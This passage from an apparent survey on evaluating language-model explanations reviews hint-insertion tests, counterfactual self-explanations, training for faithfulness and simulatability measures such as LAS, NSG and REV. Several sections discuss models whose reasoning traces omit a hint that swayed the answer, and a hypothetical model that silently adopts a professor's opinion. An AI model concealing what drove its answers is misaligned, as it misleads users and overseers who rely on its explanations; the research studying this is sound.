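Zaman and Srivastava (2025) describe and use two more drastic versions of this test in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*. The first replaces the entire trace with three dots and checks whether the answer changes. The second changes the model's parameters so that it "unlearns" one reasoning step, then has it answer without writing a trace. A different answer suggests the model had been relying on that step internally. The unlearning test works only when the model gives the same answer with and without a trace.

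### Comparing the importance scores of answer and rationale

A measure called CC-SHAP uses the importance scores described earlier to compare how much each input word contributed to the answer with how much it contributed to the rationale. For the classifier that outputs "contradiction" because a hypothesis about selling bamboo sticks contains "not", the scores for the answer would be concentrated on "not", while the scores for a rationale about taking money would probably be highest for "selling" and "money". The low agreement would reveal the problem without anyone having to guess the cue in advance.

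Matching scores are weaker evidence. In the race dog example, the model that only checks whether two sentences name different places could write a rationale about race tracks based on "track" and "yard". The comparison would not reveal its cruder rule. CC-SHAP also has the same difficulties as SHAP, such as how to fill the gaps left by missing words.

### Counterfactual explanations written by the model itself

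When a model writes a counterfactual explanation of its own answer, the explanation contains its own test. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, used three steps:

1. The model labels a text.
2. It edits the text as little as possible so that its label would change.
3. It labels the edited text.

The flip rate is the share of edits that change the label. Kalyvas and colleagues tested ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with between 1 billion and just over 70 billion parameters, on movie reviews and e-SNLI. Larger models did much better, with a correlation of 0.87 between size and flip rate. Each doubling in size went with an increase of about 12 percentage points in the flip rate.

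Another measure was the share of a model's edits that fell on words people had highlighted as evidence. In one condition, the model had to identify the key reasons for its label before editing the text. Its edits became smaller and matched the human highlights better, but they changed the label less often. With this extra step, the explanations looked better but were less faithful, at least as measured by how often the edits changed the label.

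However, a high flip rate doesn't show that the edits identify what led to the original labels. Suppose a model labels a movie review "negative" because it contains the name of an actor who mostly appears in bad films. The model changes "dreadful" to "wonderful", and its label becomes "positive". The model has correctly predicted its behavior on the new text, but its edit doesn't reveal that the actor's name led to the original label.

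### Whether a faithful rationale has to name the hint

Zaman and Srivastava argue that hint tests wrongly count incomplete explanations as unfaithful. Like Jacovi and Goldberg, they point out that any readable account of a model's computation has to leave things out. The rationale about race tracks omits the assumption that both sentences describe the same moment, and few people would call it unfaithful for that reason. On this view, a trace that doesn't mention the professor may still accurately describe the rest of the reasoning.

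To support this, Zaman and Srivastava tested three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The hint test classified at least 80% of the relevant traces as unfaithful in every setting. They then applied the other tests to those traces. Replacing the trace with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% for one model and hint. For the smallest model, the unlearning test found at least one influential step in at least half of the traces it could be applied to.

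They also generated 128 responses to each question and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* traces would mention the hint:

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of responses that switched to the hinted answer, c is the number of those whose traces mention the hint, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With the professor hint, one model reached almost 0.9 at k = 16, while the other two stayed below 0.5. For hints given as metadata or as black squares next to an answer, additional traces made little difference. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that many traces that omit the professor are incomplete, because the model sometimes does mention the hint.

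A model can score high on this measure even if its traces rarely mention the hint. If each trace has a 13% chance of mentioning it, the chance that at least one of 16 does is 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 0.89. But a user normally gets only one trace, which in this example would omit the hint 87% of the time.

The strongest part of the reply is its analysis of whether hints affect the answer *through* the trace. Zaman and Srivastava found that a trace can carry part of a hint's influence to the answer even if it doesn't mention the hint, so such a trace is not just a story made up after the decision. But suppose the hint is a professor's opinion that the answer is C, the model writes a false chemical argument for C, and that argument leads it to answer C. The trace is causally faithful because the answer depends on it. A reader would still think the model chose C because of the chemistry, and would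 not expect the answer to change if someone deleted the professor's opinion.

Zaman and Srivastava are right that a missing hint doesn't prove the whole trace false, but it does show that the trace omits something the answer depended on. That omission may be what matters most to a reader who wants to know about undue influence. Predictive tests such as Normalized Simulatability Gain instead measure whether an explanation improves predictions of the model's answers.

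### Consistent outputs and inner causes

In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023), Parcalabescu and Frank argue that nearly all these tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other, rather than whether an explanation describes the process inside the model. An insertion test, for example, compares two answers and a rationale, all of which are outputs. Two models with different internal processes could produce the same outputs throughout the test and get the same score. CC-SHAP has this limitation too, since SHAP calculates its scores from changes in the output.

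Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, add that the standard tests depend on models answering consistently, which language models don't do. The same model can give different answers to the same question, and even removing a comma can change its answer. Some of the switches in a hint test may therefore be unrelated to the hint's content. In a question with four choices, a random switch would land on the hinted answer about a third of the time. Young ran each question once per condition, with settings meant to make the output repeatable, so the study can't show how many switches were accidental. Repeated runs without the hint, and with an irrelevant sentence in its place, would give an estimate.

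When words are deleted, a model can fall back on what it learned in training and give the same label, as described earlier. Herrewijnen and colleagues acknowledge that an unchanged label could be evidence against an explanation that attributes the label to the deleted words. They conclude that existing tests are unsuitable for self-explanations, which seems too strong for insertion tests with proper controls. If a hint reliably changes the answer and the rationale never mentions it, the rationale is missing a cause, whatever goes on inside the model. Passing such a test proves much less than failing it, because something that nobody thought to insert may have influenced the model.

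Some researchers have tried to get closer to the internal process. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) identifies concepts that are active inside a model both when it answers directly and when it writes a trace. It then removes these shared concepts from the model's internal state during the direct answer and measures

Δp = P(answer) − P(answer after removal)

A large drop means that the answer depended on concepts that were also active while the model wrote its trace. This is better evidence of what caused the answer inside the model than comparing outputs, but it requires access to the model's internals and a reliable way to identify concepts in them. A concept can also be active while the model writes a trace but not appear in the text.

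Measures of faithfulness also need to be tested, ideally on models whose reasons are known. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) creates such models by editing the facts a model stores. One edited model stores the false claim that Rihanna is a researcher, and another that she is a lawyer. Both answer "No" when asked whether she is a singer, but for different reasons. An explanation that calls her a researcher is faithful for the first model and unfaithful for the second, so a good measure should score it higher for the first.

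### Training models to mention what influenced them

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, turned the insertion test into a training method. They inserted either random words or opinions such as "My teacher believes the answer is B". The model answered each question with and without the insertion, then explained its answer to the version with the insertion. The reward was 1 if the explanation mentioned an insertion that had changed the answer or omitted one that had not, and 0 otherwise. Half of the insertions had changed the answer, so a model that always or never mentioned them would earn only 0.5 on average.

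The table shows the phi-CCT correlation before and after training for models with 8 billion parameters. The models trained on the familiar datasets, which are e-SNLI and a dataset about social situations. The new datasets cover common sense and questions that need several steps.

| Model | Insertion | Familiar datasets | New datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | Random words | 0.05 → 0.54 | −0.07 → 0.07 |
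| Qwen3 | Random words | 0.21 → 0.40 | 0.07 → 0.09 |
| Llama 3.1 | Opinions | 0.04 → 0.66 | 0.01 → 0.25 |
| Qwen3 | Opinions | 0.06 → 0.61 | 0.05 → 0.69 |

The gains on familiar datasets are large. On new datasets, training with opinions carried over well for Qwen3 and partly for Llama, while correlations for random words stayed close to zero.

Training on one kind of insertion helped little with the other. Training Llama on opinions raised its score on random words in the familiar datasets from 0.05 to 0.18, while training it on random words raised its score on opinions only from 0.04 to 0.06. The paper's main text describes the reverse, transfer from random words to opinions, but its detailed results don't support that. Qwen3 did no better on random words after training on opinions.

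Cheah and colleagues also trained models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. The models improved at this on familiar data, but their explanations still left out the influences they had learned to detect. Rewarding the explanations themselves was more effective, but it also made them shorter, which may leave readers with less context. The explanations did not copy more of the prompt, so repetition doesn't explain the higher correlations.

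Cheah and colleagues labelled the insertions as influential or not before training began, and a weakness is that they did not update these labels as the model changed. They acknowledge that part of the gain may come from the model's decisions drifting towards the old labels rather than from better explanations.

The results for opinions may also have a simpler cause. The inserted opinion always favors a wrong answer, and the model can see its own answer when it writes the explanation, so it could score well by mentioning the teacher whenever its answer matches the teacher's. Anyone reading the question and the answer could apply the same rule without knowing how the model reasoned. The rule wouldn't work for random words, because they don't point to a particular answer, and the training failed to carry over to new datasets for random words.

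## Testing whether explanations help people predict the model

Someone who understands how a model reached one output should be better at predicting others. Simulation tests measure this by comparing how accurately people predict the model's outputs with and without explanations. In forward simulation, the observer predicts the model's output for a given input. In counterfactual simulation, as Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed it, the observer looks for a change to the input that would alter the output. Later researchers instead show the observer an input and its output, then ask what the model would output for a changed version of that input.

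The observer must predict the model's answer, even if that answer is wrong, because giving the correct answer only shows an understanding of the task. If a model is right 90% of the time, an observer who knows nothing about it can predict 90% of its outputs by giving the correct answer every time. Researchers can lower that observer's score to 50% by including as many wrong outputs as right ones.

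### Rationales that give away the answer

A forward test stops working if the observer reads an explanation of the output they have to predict. If a rationale ends with "so the sentences contradict each other", anyone can predict the label. Less obvious wording can also reveal it, such as "does not imply" for neutral pairs in e-SNLI. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, estimated that human-written rationales give away the label about 85% of the time in CoS-E and 97% in e-SNLI. They don't consider this a fault, since a good reason for an answer will often reveal the answer. But a test that rewards revealing the label can't distinguish a good rationale from one that only repeats the label.

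Their leakage-adjusted simulatability score (LAS) uses three predictions for each item. Let *a* be 1 if the observer predicts the output correctly from the input and the rationale together, and 0 otherwise. Let *b* be the same for the input alone, and *k* for the rationale alone. A rationale with *k* = 1 counts as leaking. Then

LAS₀ = average of (a − b) over items with k = 0

LAS₁ = average of (a − b) over items with k = 1

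LAS = ½ (LAS₀ + LAS₁)

Suppose that 900 of 1,000 rationales leak the label, and that they raise the observer's accuracy from 80% to 99%. The other 100 lower it from 70% to 55%. The overall gain is 0.9 × 19 − 0.1 × 15 = 15.6 percentage points, but the LAS, which gives the two groups equal weight, is only (19 − 15) / 2 = 2 points.

The observer in this study was a T5 model trained to predict the outputs. On CoS-E, it predicted 92.3% of one system's outputs when given that system's rationales, and 90.1% of human labels when given human-written rationales. But the system's LAS was only −1.3, compared with 14.7 for people. The best system, which wrote a rationale for every possible answer and then compared them to choose one, had an LAS of 10.3.

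A weakness of the score is that it weights both groups equally, even when one is very small. If 97% of e-SNLI rationales leak, the remaining 3%, about 300 of the 10,000 test pairs, determine half of the result.

Three of the researchers also acted as the observer for 600 items. Their item-by-item scores had a correlation of only 0.29 with T5's. People were better than T5 at predicting people's labels and worse at predicting the outputs of other models, with an average difference of about 13 points. A language model is therefore an imperfect substitute for a human observer, which matters for most of the later studies.

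### An experiment with students

Counterfactual tests largely avoid leakage because the explanation is for a different input from the one being tested. Forward tests can also avoid it if observers study explanations of some inputs and then predict the model's outputs for other inputs without explanations. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, used both designs with 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The students made 2,166 predictions about two kinds of classifier. One labeled excerpts from movie reviews as positive or negative, and the other used personal records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

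Hase and Bansal compared five kinds of explanation:

- **LIME** gave scores for up to five words or features.
- **Anchor** gave a rule, such as a word whose presence makes the same output very likely.
- **Decision boundary** changed the input step by step until the output changed.
- **Prototype** showed a similar case that a specially built classifier had used for its prediction, with the features that made it similar.
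- **Composite** combined the other four.

In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the classifier's outputs, then predicted its outputs for new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again. In the counterfactual test, they predicted outputs for changed inputs, first without explanations of the original outputs and then with them. Right and wrong outputs were equally common, and half of the changed inputs received the same output as the originals.

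The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points. The first two result columns and the last two group the same predictions differently.

| | Movie reviews | Income records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 | **+11.3** | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | **+9.5** |
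| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only the two results in bold are statistically significant at the 5% level. Even if no method worked, about one of the 20 comparisons would be expected to reach significance by chance. The estimates are also imprecise. For LIME on income records, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 20 points. Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement to the explanations, but the students also saw the material a second time, so practice may have contributed.

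One review in the counterfactual test shows how explanations can fail. The classifier labeled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. In the changed version, "teary" replaced "bittersweet", "vibrant" replaced "rich" and "devoid" replaced "human", and the label became negative. Anchor's rule was that "bittersweet" makes a positive label likely, which did not apply to the changed review because it no longer contained that word. LIME's scores for its five words were all too small to suggest that changing them would matter. After seeing explanations, students predicted correctly in only 7 of 13 cases.

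The students also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for an output. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings went with better predictions. The composite explanations were among the best rated, although they did not clearly improve the students' accuracy on either kind of data.

### Generality and precision

None of those five methods produced free-text rationales. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) tested rationales from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by comparing what the rationales implied about other questions with the models' actual answers. When asked whether it is hard to get a BLT (a bacon sandwich) in Casablanca, GPT-4 answered yes, because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to answer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but GPT-4 answered that it wasn't.

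For each rationale, language models wrote about ten related questions. Annotators then decided whether the rationale implied an answer to each one. "Omnivores can use chopsticks" implies that pigs can use chopsticks, because pigs are omnivores. "Omnivores can eat meat" implies nothing about chopsticks, so the test leaves that question out. If C is the set of remaining questions,

precision = (number of questions in C where the model gives the implied answer) / (number of questions in C)

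generality = 1 − average similarity between two different questions in C

If a rationale implies answers to six questions and the model gives five of those answers, the rationale's precision is 5/6. Generality is higher when the questions differ more. A rationale about all birds applies to more varied questions than one about eagles, but it also has more chances to be wrong.

On yes-or-no questions that require several facts, precision was 77% for GPT-3.5 and between 81% and 84% for GPT-4. Chen and colleagues had expected reasoning written before the answer to be more precise than an explanation written after it, but found no clear difference. They also made a model explain the answer it had not chosen, which reduced precision from 83% to 38%, so the measure evidently depends on the rationale's content. But there is no comparison without explanations, so a precision of 80% doesn't show how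 much the rationale helped. A reader might have predicted many of the same answers from the original question and answer alone.

Precision had almost no correlation (about 0.01) with plausibility, which annotators judged by rating the rationales for factual correctness and logical coherence. The annotators' ratings correlated with each other at about 0.39, so disagreement between them can't explain a result this close to zero. The rationale about Casablanca is typical in being coherent and informative but misleading about GPT-4. Chen and colleagues conclude that training models to write explanations people approve of may not make those explanations more precise.

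### Normalized Simulatability Gain

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, added the missing comparison. A predictor sees a question, the model's answer and a changed question, and predicts the model's answer to the changed question, once without and once with the model's explanation. Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG) is

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

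If accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.79, the NSG is 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30. The explanations removed a net 30% of the predictor's errors. A rise from 0.90 to 0.93 also gives 0.30, because there were fewer errors to remove. An NSG of 1 means perfect prediction, and a negative value means that the explanations made predictions less accurate.

The study covered 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families and 7,000 pairs of questions. The questions came from seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas for self-driving cars. One question described a patient's age, chest pain and test results and asked whether the patient had heart disease. The changed question described another real case that differed in at most two features, except in the moral dilemmas, which needed separate processing. Using real cases avoids the unnatural text that random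 word insertions can produce.

Five language models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, made all the predictions, and no people took part. Explanations raised their average accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, depending on the model being explained, which is an NSG of 11% to 37%. The gains also varied widely by topic, with an average NSG of 43% for predicting diabetes and 6% for the moral dilemmas.

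Explanations misled all five predictors in 5.8% of cases for Gemini 3 Flash and 15.1% for the smallest Qwen 3 model. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car would continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the men and women were swapped.

Models sometimes give different answers to the same question, which no explanation could help a predictor foresee. Mayne and colleagues measured the effect of this by having two models answer the changed questions many times. An ideal predictor that always gave the model's most common answer to each question would have reached an NSG of 78% for one model and 91% for the other. With the explanations, NSG was about 35% for both, so inconsistent answers account for only part of the shortfall.

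### People compared with language-model predictors

Explanations that help language models predict a model's answers may not help people as much. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested both on yes-or-no questions that require background knowledge. With explanations, a weaker language-model judge improved by about 30 percentage points on average, and a stronger one by about 15. In a smaller test with 28 people and explanations from GPT-4, accuracy rose by only 2 points, from 61.4% to 63.4%.

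People's average confidence, however, rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. They made only about 15 more correct predictions across the 700 changed questions, a difference that could be due to chance. The study therefore gives little support to its conclusion that explanations consistently improve people's predictions.

The results also depended on how Hong and Roth produced the changed questions. They had three language models write some and made the rest with specific kinds of edits.

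| Changed question | People's accuracy without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| Assumed fact changed ("If there were no king but a president…") | 36% | 40% |
| Supporting facts added | 76% | 82% |
| Key term replaced by a related one | 76% | 80% |
| Quantifier changed ("all birds" to "some birds") | 82% | 84% |

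Without explanations, people's accuracy ranged from 36% to 82%, and explanations changed it by much less than that spread. Many edits that replace a term or quantifier leave the answer the same, so people could do well by expecting the model to repeat its first answer. When an edit changed an assumed fact, people did worse than random guessing, and the explanations often didn't address the altered condition.

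Explanations also helped the two judges most on different kinds of questions. The weaker judge usually gained most on questions with a replaced term, while questions with a changed quantifier were among those where the stronger judge gained most. When supporting facts were added to a question, the stronger judge had little to gain from an explanation because it already predicted 63% of those answers without one, compared with 41% for the weaker judge.

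Participants' written comments suggest when explanations help. Some participants found a general criterion in the explanation and applied it to the new question. One participant noted that programs such as the National School Lunch Program provide lunches to *eligible* students, and inferred that the model's answer would be that few students are guaranteed lunch. But another explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant took this to mean that the model would classify police work as dangerous and changed a correct prediction to a wrong one.

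Judges and people gave the same yes-or-no prediction only about 60% of the time, compared with about 50% for two random guessers. This is weak evidence that such judges can estimate how much an explanation helps people.

### Attributions put into words

Hong and Roth's next paper, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, compares rationales with importance scores expressed as sentences. Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered questions about short passages. A program found the sentence or word in the passage that most influenced each answer and put it into a template, such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". GPT-5 mini then predicted the model's answer to another question about the same passage, with and without an explanation. The table shows how much explanations changed the share of exactly correct predictions across 1,204 pairs of questions.

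| Explanation | Gain for the three models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought, written before the answer | +18.4 to +24.0 |
| Most influential sentence | +9.9 to +16.9 |
| Most influential sentence and its most influential word | +8.1 to +8.9 |
| Post-hoc explanation by the model | +2.8 to +4.5 |
| Influential sentence and word, reworded by a language model | +1.7 to +2.4 |
| Most influential word | −1.1 to +0.6 |

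The choice of sentence seems to matter. For one of the models, a randomly chosen sentence improved predictions by 4.5 points, compared with 16.9 for the most influential sentence. But when DeepSeek-R1 replaced GPT-5 mini as the judge, the gain from the influential sentence fell to 3.9 points, while the gain from chain of thought stayed large, at 17.9.

These gains may arise simply because explanations that quote the passage give the judge facts missing from its instructions. As printed in the paper, those instructions contain both questions and the model's first answer but not the passage. In one example, the question is who patented a compound engine in 1805. According to the influential sentence, the same man, Arthur Woolf, also invented a method of reducing heating and cooling in 1804. If the next question were when he invented that method, the judge could find the answer in the quoted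 sentence without learning anything about the model.

In this example, the reworded and post-hoc explanations both omit the method and the year 1804. The reworded explanation is more fluent but supplies fewer facts, which may be why reworded explanations helped so little. Chains of thought sometimes addressed the next question directly. One follow-up question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the chain of thought already included the fact that the passage doesn't mention that office. Repeating the test with the passage also visible to the judge would show how much of the ranking remains.

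### From better prediction to faithfulness

Mayne and colleagues argue that a faithful explanation reveals the criteria behind a decision, and should therefore help an observer predict decisions about similar cases. As in LIME, they judge an explanation by how well it predicts outputs near one input. They prefer this measure to planted-hint tests because stronger models are less likely to follow the hints, so those tests have less to measure.

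A plausible explanation could help predict a model's behavior even if it contains no information that only the model has. To test for such information, researchers replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. If explanations contain information that only the model itself has, the model's own explanation should help more than the replacement.

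| Family | NSG with the model's own explanation | NSG with another model's explanation | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

In every family, the models' own explanations did better than explanations from other models, even when those models were stronger. For most families, part of the advantage may come from the reasoning trace, which the model could use when explaining its answer. The Gemma 3 models don't produce one, but their own explanations still had a small advantage. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of how they decide.

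But the same table contains the strongest objection to inferring faithfulness from better prediction. Explanations written by other models, which had no access to the model being explained, achieved 88% to 95% of the gain. An account of how age and chest pain relate to heart disease will help predict any model that knows some medicine. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* similarly reports that one model's chain of thought improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points and of the other two models' answers by an average of 18.2 points.

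An explanation from another model may still be accurate. If two models diagnose heart disease by similar criteria, one can describe the other's criteria by describing its own. The shared gain therefore doesn't show that the explanations are false, but most of the gain would be there even if models had no knowledge of their own decisions. The better evidence for self-knowledge is the small difference of 1.7 to 4.3 points.

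Even an explanation that names the wrong cause can help people predict a model's answers. Suppose a model diagnoses heart disease from a flat line on a heart tracing, but its explanation cites chest pain during exercise. If patients with one sign usually have the other, people who rely on the false explanation will still often predict the model's answers correctly for real patients. Using real cases makes the test more natural but makes such errors harder to detect. An artificial case with only one of the two signs would reveal the error.

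A faithful explanation may not help people predict the model. Chen and colleagues point out that a model's full list of parameters is perfectly faithful, in the sense that it determines every output, but people can't use it to predict anything.

NSG is also an average over ordinary cases. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that the models they tested had no clear incentive to misreport their reasons, and that a good average may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case. For example, a model might answer medical questions sensibly but adopt any opinion attributed to a professor, and never mention this in its explanations. If the test questions didn't mention a professor, its explanations could have a high NSG and the test wouldn't reveal the omission.

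## Ratings of rationales and their use to people answering questions

Someone who asks a question usually cares more about the answer than about the model. Measuring how much a rationale helps people answer questions (its human utility) requires an experiment in which people answer them, so researchers have mostly relied on easier measures.

### Overlap with human-written rationales

The easiest measures to use compare a model's rationale with one that a person wrote for the same item. BLEU and ROUGE count shared word sequences. BERTScore compares the words' embeddings instead, so "film" and "movie" count as similar. All three can give a good rationale a low score, because an answer can have many valid explanations. "The dog can't be in two places at once" is a good rationale for the race dog pair, but it has little in common with the crowd worker's sentence about race tracks and yards.

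Kunz, Jirénius and colleagues (2022), in *Human Ratings Do Not Reflect Downstream Utility*, compared two versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. One was trained only to write rationales, and the other was also trained to predict the label. On ECQA, the first version's rationales were closer to the human-written ones, with a BERTScore of 0.31 compared with 0.25. Three of the researchers also rated them higher, finding valid reasoning in 28.5% of them, compared with 10.7% of the second version's. But a classifier given the questions and rationales did about equally well with both, answering 46.0% of questions correctly with the first version's rationales and 46.8% with the second's.

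The lower-rated rationales contained more new information, although about 64% of those that added information were factually wrong. Kunz and colleagues suggest that even false rationales may give the classifier useful context. However, the classifier had trained on each version's rationales and could learn which parts to ignore, while a person reading a single false rationale has not had that training.

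### Quality ratings

In their study of GPT-3, Wiegreffe and colleagues asked people whether each rationale was acceptable and had them rate six more specific qualities. Acceptability had a correlation of 0.31 with grammar, 0.22 with supporting the label, 0.17 with factual accuracy and only 0.05 with new information. Raters accepted GPT-3's rationales more often than ECQA's, even though GPT-3's averaged 0.1 for new information and ECQA's 0.6, on a scale from −1 to 1. Part of the reason may be that ECQA's rationales also explain why the other choices are wrong, which raters may have considered too much information.

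The raters often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was 0.48 for CommonsenseQA and 0.31 for SNLI. The raters also saw the correct answer next to each rationale, so their ratings can't show whether the rationale would have led them to that answer.

### Measuring new information

*Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (2022) reports that 88% of ECQA's rationales give people additional background information, compared with 7% of CoS-E's. Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, developed an automatic score for this. They first turn the question and answer into a sentence that explains nothing, such as "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." They then measure how much the rationale helps a model predict the answer beyond what this sentence already provides:

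REV = log g(y given r and b) − log g′(y given b)

Here y is the answer, r is the rationale and b is the empty sentence. The evaluators g and g′ are two T5 models trained on human-written rationales, and each outputs a probability for the answer. If g′ gives "refrigerator" a probability of 0.4 and a rationale about cold slowing decay raises it to 0.8, the REV is log 2, or about 0.69. A rationale that only repeats the empty sentence scores about 0, and one that supports "pantry" scores below 0.

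The table shows average scores for rationales written by humans and rationales written by a T5 model that received the correct answer. QuaRTz is a dataset of questions about how one quantity affects another.

| Dataset | Human-written | Model-written |
|---|---|---|
| QuaRTz | 1.39 | 1.37 |
| ECQA | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| CoS-E | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| e-SNLI | 0.08 | 0.01 |

The low score for CoS-E fits its known problems. Chen and colleagues attribute the even lower score for e-SNLI to rationales that follow templates, but the method may also be responsible. REV can't exceed −log g′(y given b), so it is always low when the empty sentence b makes the label easy to guess. For an entailment pair, that sentence is something like "A dog running in the surf indicates a dog is at the beach", and the word "indicates" probably gives the label away.

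On 230 ECQA questions, REV ranked four sources of rationales in the same order as crowd workers did. Leakage-adjusted simulatability swapped two of the sources and gave high scores to the uninformative sentences. REV seems better at detecting uninformative rationales, though the comparison covered only four sources.

REV doesn't detect rationales that are wrong. GPT-3 answered 77% of the CommonsenseQA questions correctly and LaMDA, a Google model, answered 59% correctly, yet GPT-3's rationales had an average REV score of 0.92 and LaMDA's had 0.99. For both models, rationales for wrong answers scored about as high as rationales for right ones. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that REV can give a high score to a good argument for a wrong answer and that it doesn't measure whether the argument's facts are true.

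### Answering before and after a rationale

Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, measured human utility directly. Crowd workers answered a question, read a model's rationale and answered again. Five people did this for each rationale, and the majority answer determined its category:

| Answer before | Answer after | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Useful |
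| Right | Right | Unsure |
| Wrong | Wrong | Not useful |
| Right | Wrong | Not useful |

The questions came from StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions take several unstated steps to answer, and OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Joshi and colleagues avoided natural language inference and CommonsenseQA because people already did better than models on those tasks and had little to learn from the models.

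The study tested three models: GPT-3 with six examples in its prompt, a T5 model with 3 billion parameters trained on 128 examples, and a T5 model with 770 million parameters trained on the full dataset. All three were weak by today's standards. On StrategyQA, where guessing gets half the answers right, they scored 60%, 57% and 67%.

| Dataset | Model | Useful | Not useful | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
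| StrategyQA | All three | 17.8% | 35.0% | 47.2% |
| | GPT-3 | 20.3% | 25.8% | 53.9% |
| | T5, 3 billion | 18.1% | 35.2% | 46.7% |
| | T5, 770 million | 15.1% | 44.1% | 40.8% |
| OpenBookQA | All three | 15.3% | 54.9% | 29.9% |
| | GPT-3 | 16.1% | 54.2% | 29.7% |
| | T5, 3 billion | 14.9% | 50.6% | 34.5% |
| | T5, 770 million | 14.9% | 59.8% | 25.3% |

One useful rationale listed 14 presidents who held office during Alan Greenspan's life, which answered the question of whether he had lived through at least 13. GPT-3's rationale on whether Al Capone could have read works from the Harlem Renaissance was also useful, though false. It said the movement began in the late 1600s, more than two centuries too early, but still led people to the correct answer, "yes".

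### What the categories hide

Joshi and colleagues describe the rationales in the "not useful" category as misleading, but this category includes people who were wrong both before and after reading, and who may simply have learned nothing. On StrategyQA, the majority was right after reading 65.0% of the rationales (17.8% useful plus 47.2% unsure). Accuracy before reading can't be worked out from the published shares, so the rationales could have changed it by anything from a gain of 17.8 points to a loss of 17.2. If everyone in the "not useful" category had been wrong from the start, accuracy rose from 47.2% to 65.0%. If they had all been right at first, it fell from 82.2% to 65.0%.

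The "unsure" category may include rationales that helped. Someone who guesses on a yes-or-no question is right half the time. If the guess is right and the rationale then teaches that person the relevant fact, the result is still "unsure". Many of the first answers probably were guesses, since people agreed little before they read the rationale (alpha of 0.18). Asking people how confident they were before and after reading it would identify some of these cases. Joshi and colleagues suggest using questions without answer choices, which are harder to guess.

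The experiment also lacks a group that saw only the model's answer. A rationale often reveals the answer, and people may have followed that answer without learning anything from the reasons. An analysis of eight properties of the rationales weakly supports this possibility. Good grammar and giving away the answer were the pair of properties that best predicted a correct second answer, but the estimate's uncertainty was more than twice its size. Being concise and adding something new, the pair Joshi and colleagues emphasize, had a smaller and similarly uncertain effect.

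### Whether cheaper measures predict utility

Joshi and colleagues found almost no relationship between a rationale's category and whether the model's own answer was correct. They measured the relationship with Theil's U, the share of uncertainty about one variable that disappears when the other is known. Theil's U was 0.035 on StrategyQA and 0.022 on OpenBookQA.

These values may make the relationship look weaker than it is. Suppose a model gives equal numbers of right and wrong answers, and people answer correctly after reading 60% of the rationales for the right answers and 40% of those for the wrong ones. Most readers would call that difference substantial, but Theil's U would be only 0.03. For GPT-3 on StrategyQA it was 0.11, close to what a split of 70% and 30% would produce. This comparison is rough because the actual data have three categories rather than two, but "no correlation"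 is still too strong a conclusion.

There is better evidence that a more accurate model doesn't always write more helpful rationales. People answered 74% of StrategyQA questions correctly after reading GPT-3's rationales and 56% after reading those of the smaller T5 model, although T5 itself was more accurate (67%, compared with 60% for GPT-3).

Similarity to the reference rationales was no better a predictor. Its correlation ratio with the categories, which also ranges from 0 to 1, was 0.041 on StrategyQA and 0.055 on OpenBookQA.

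### Follow-up questions and a score for training

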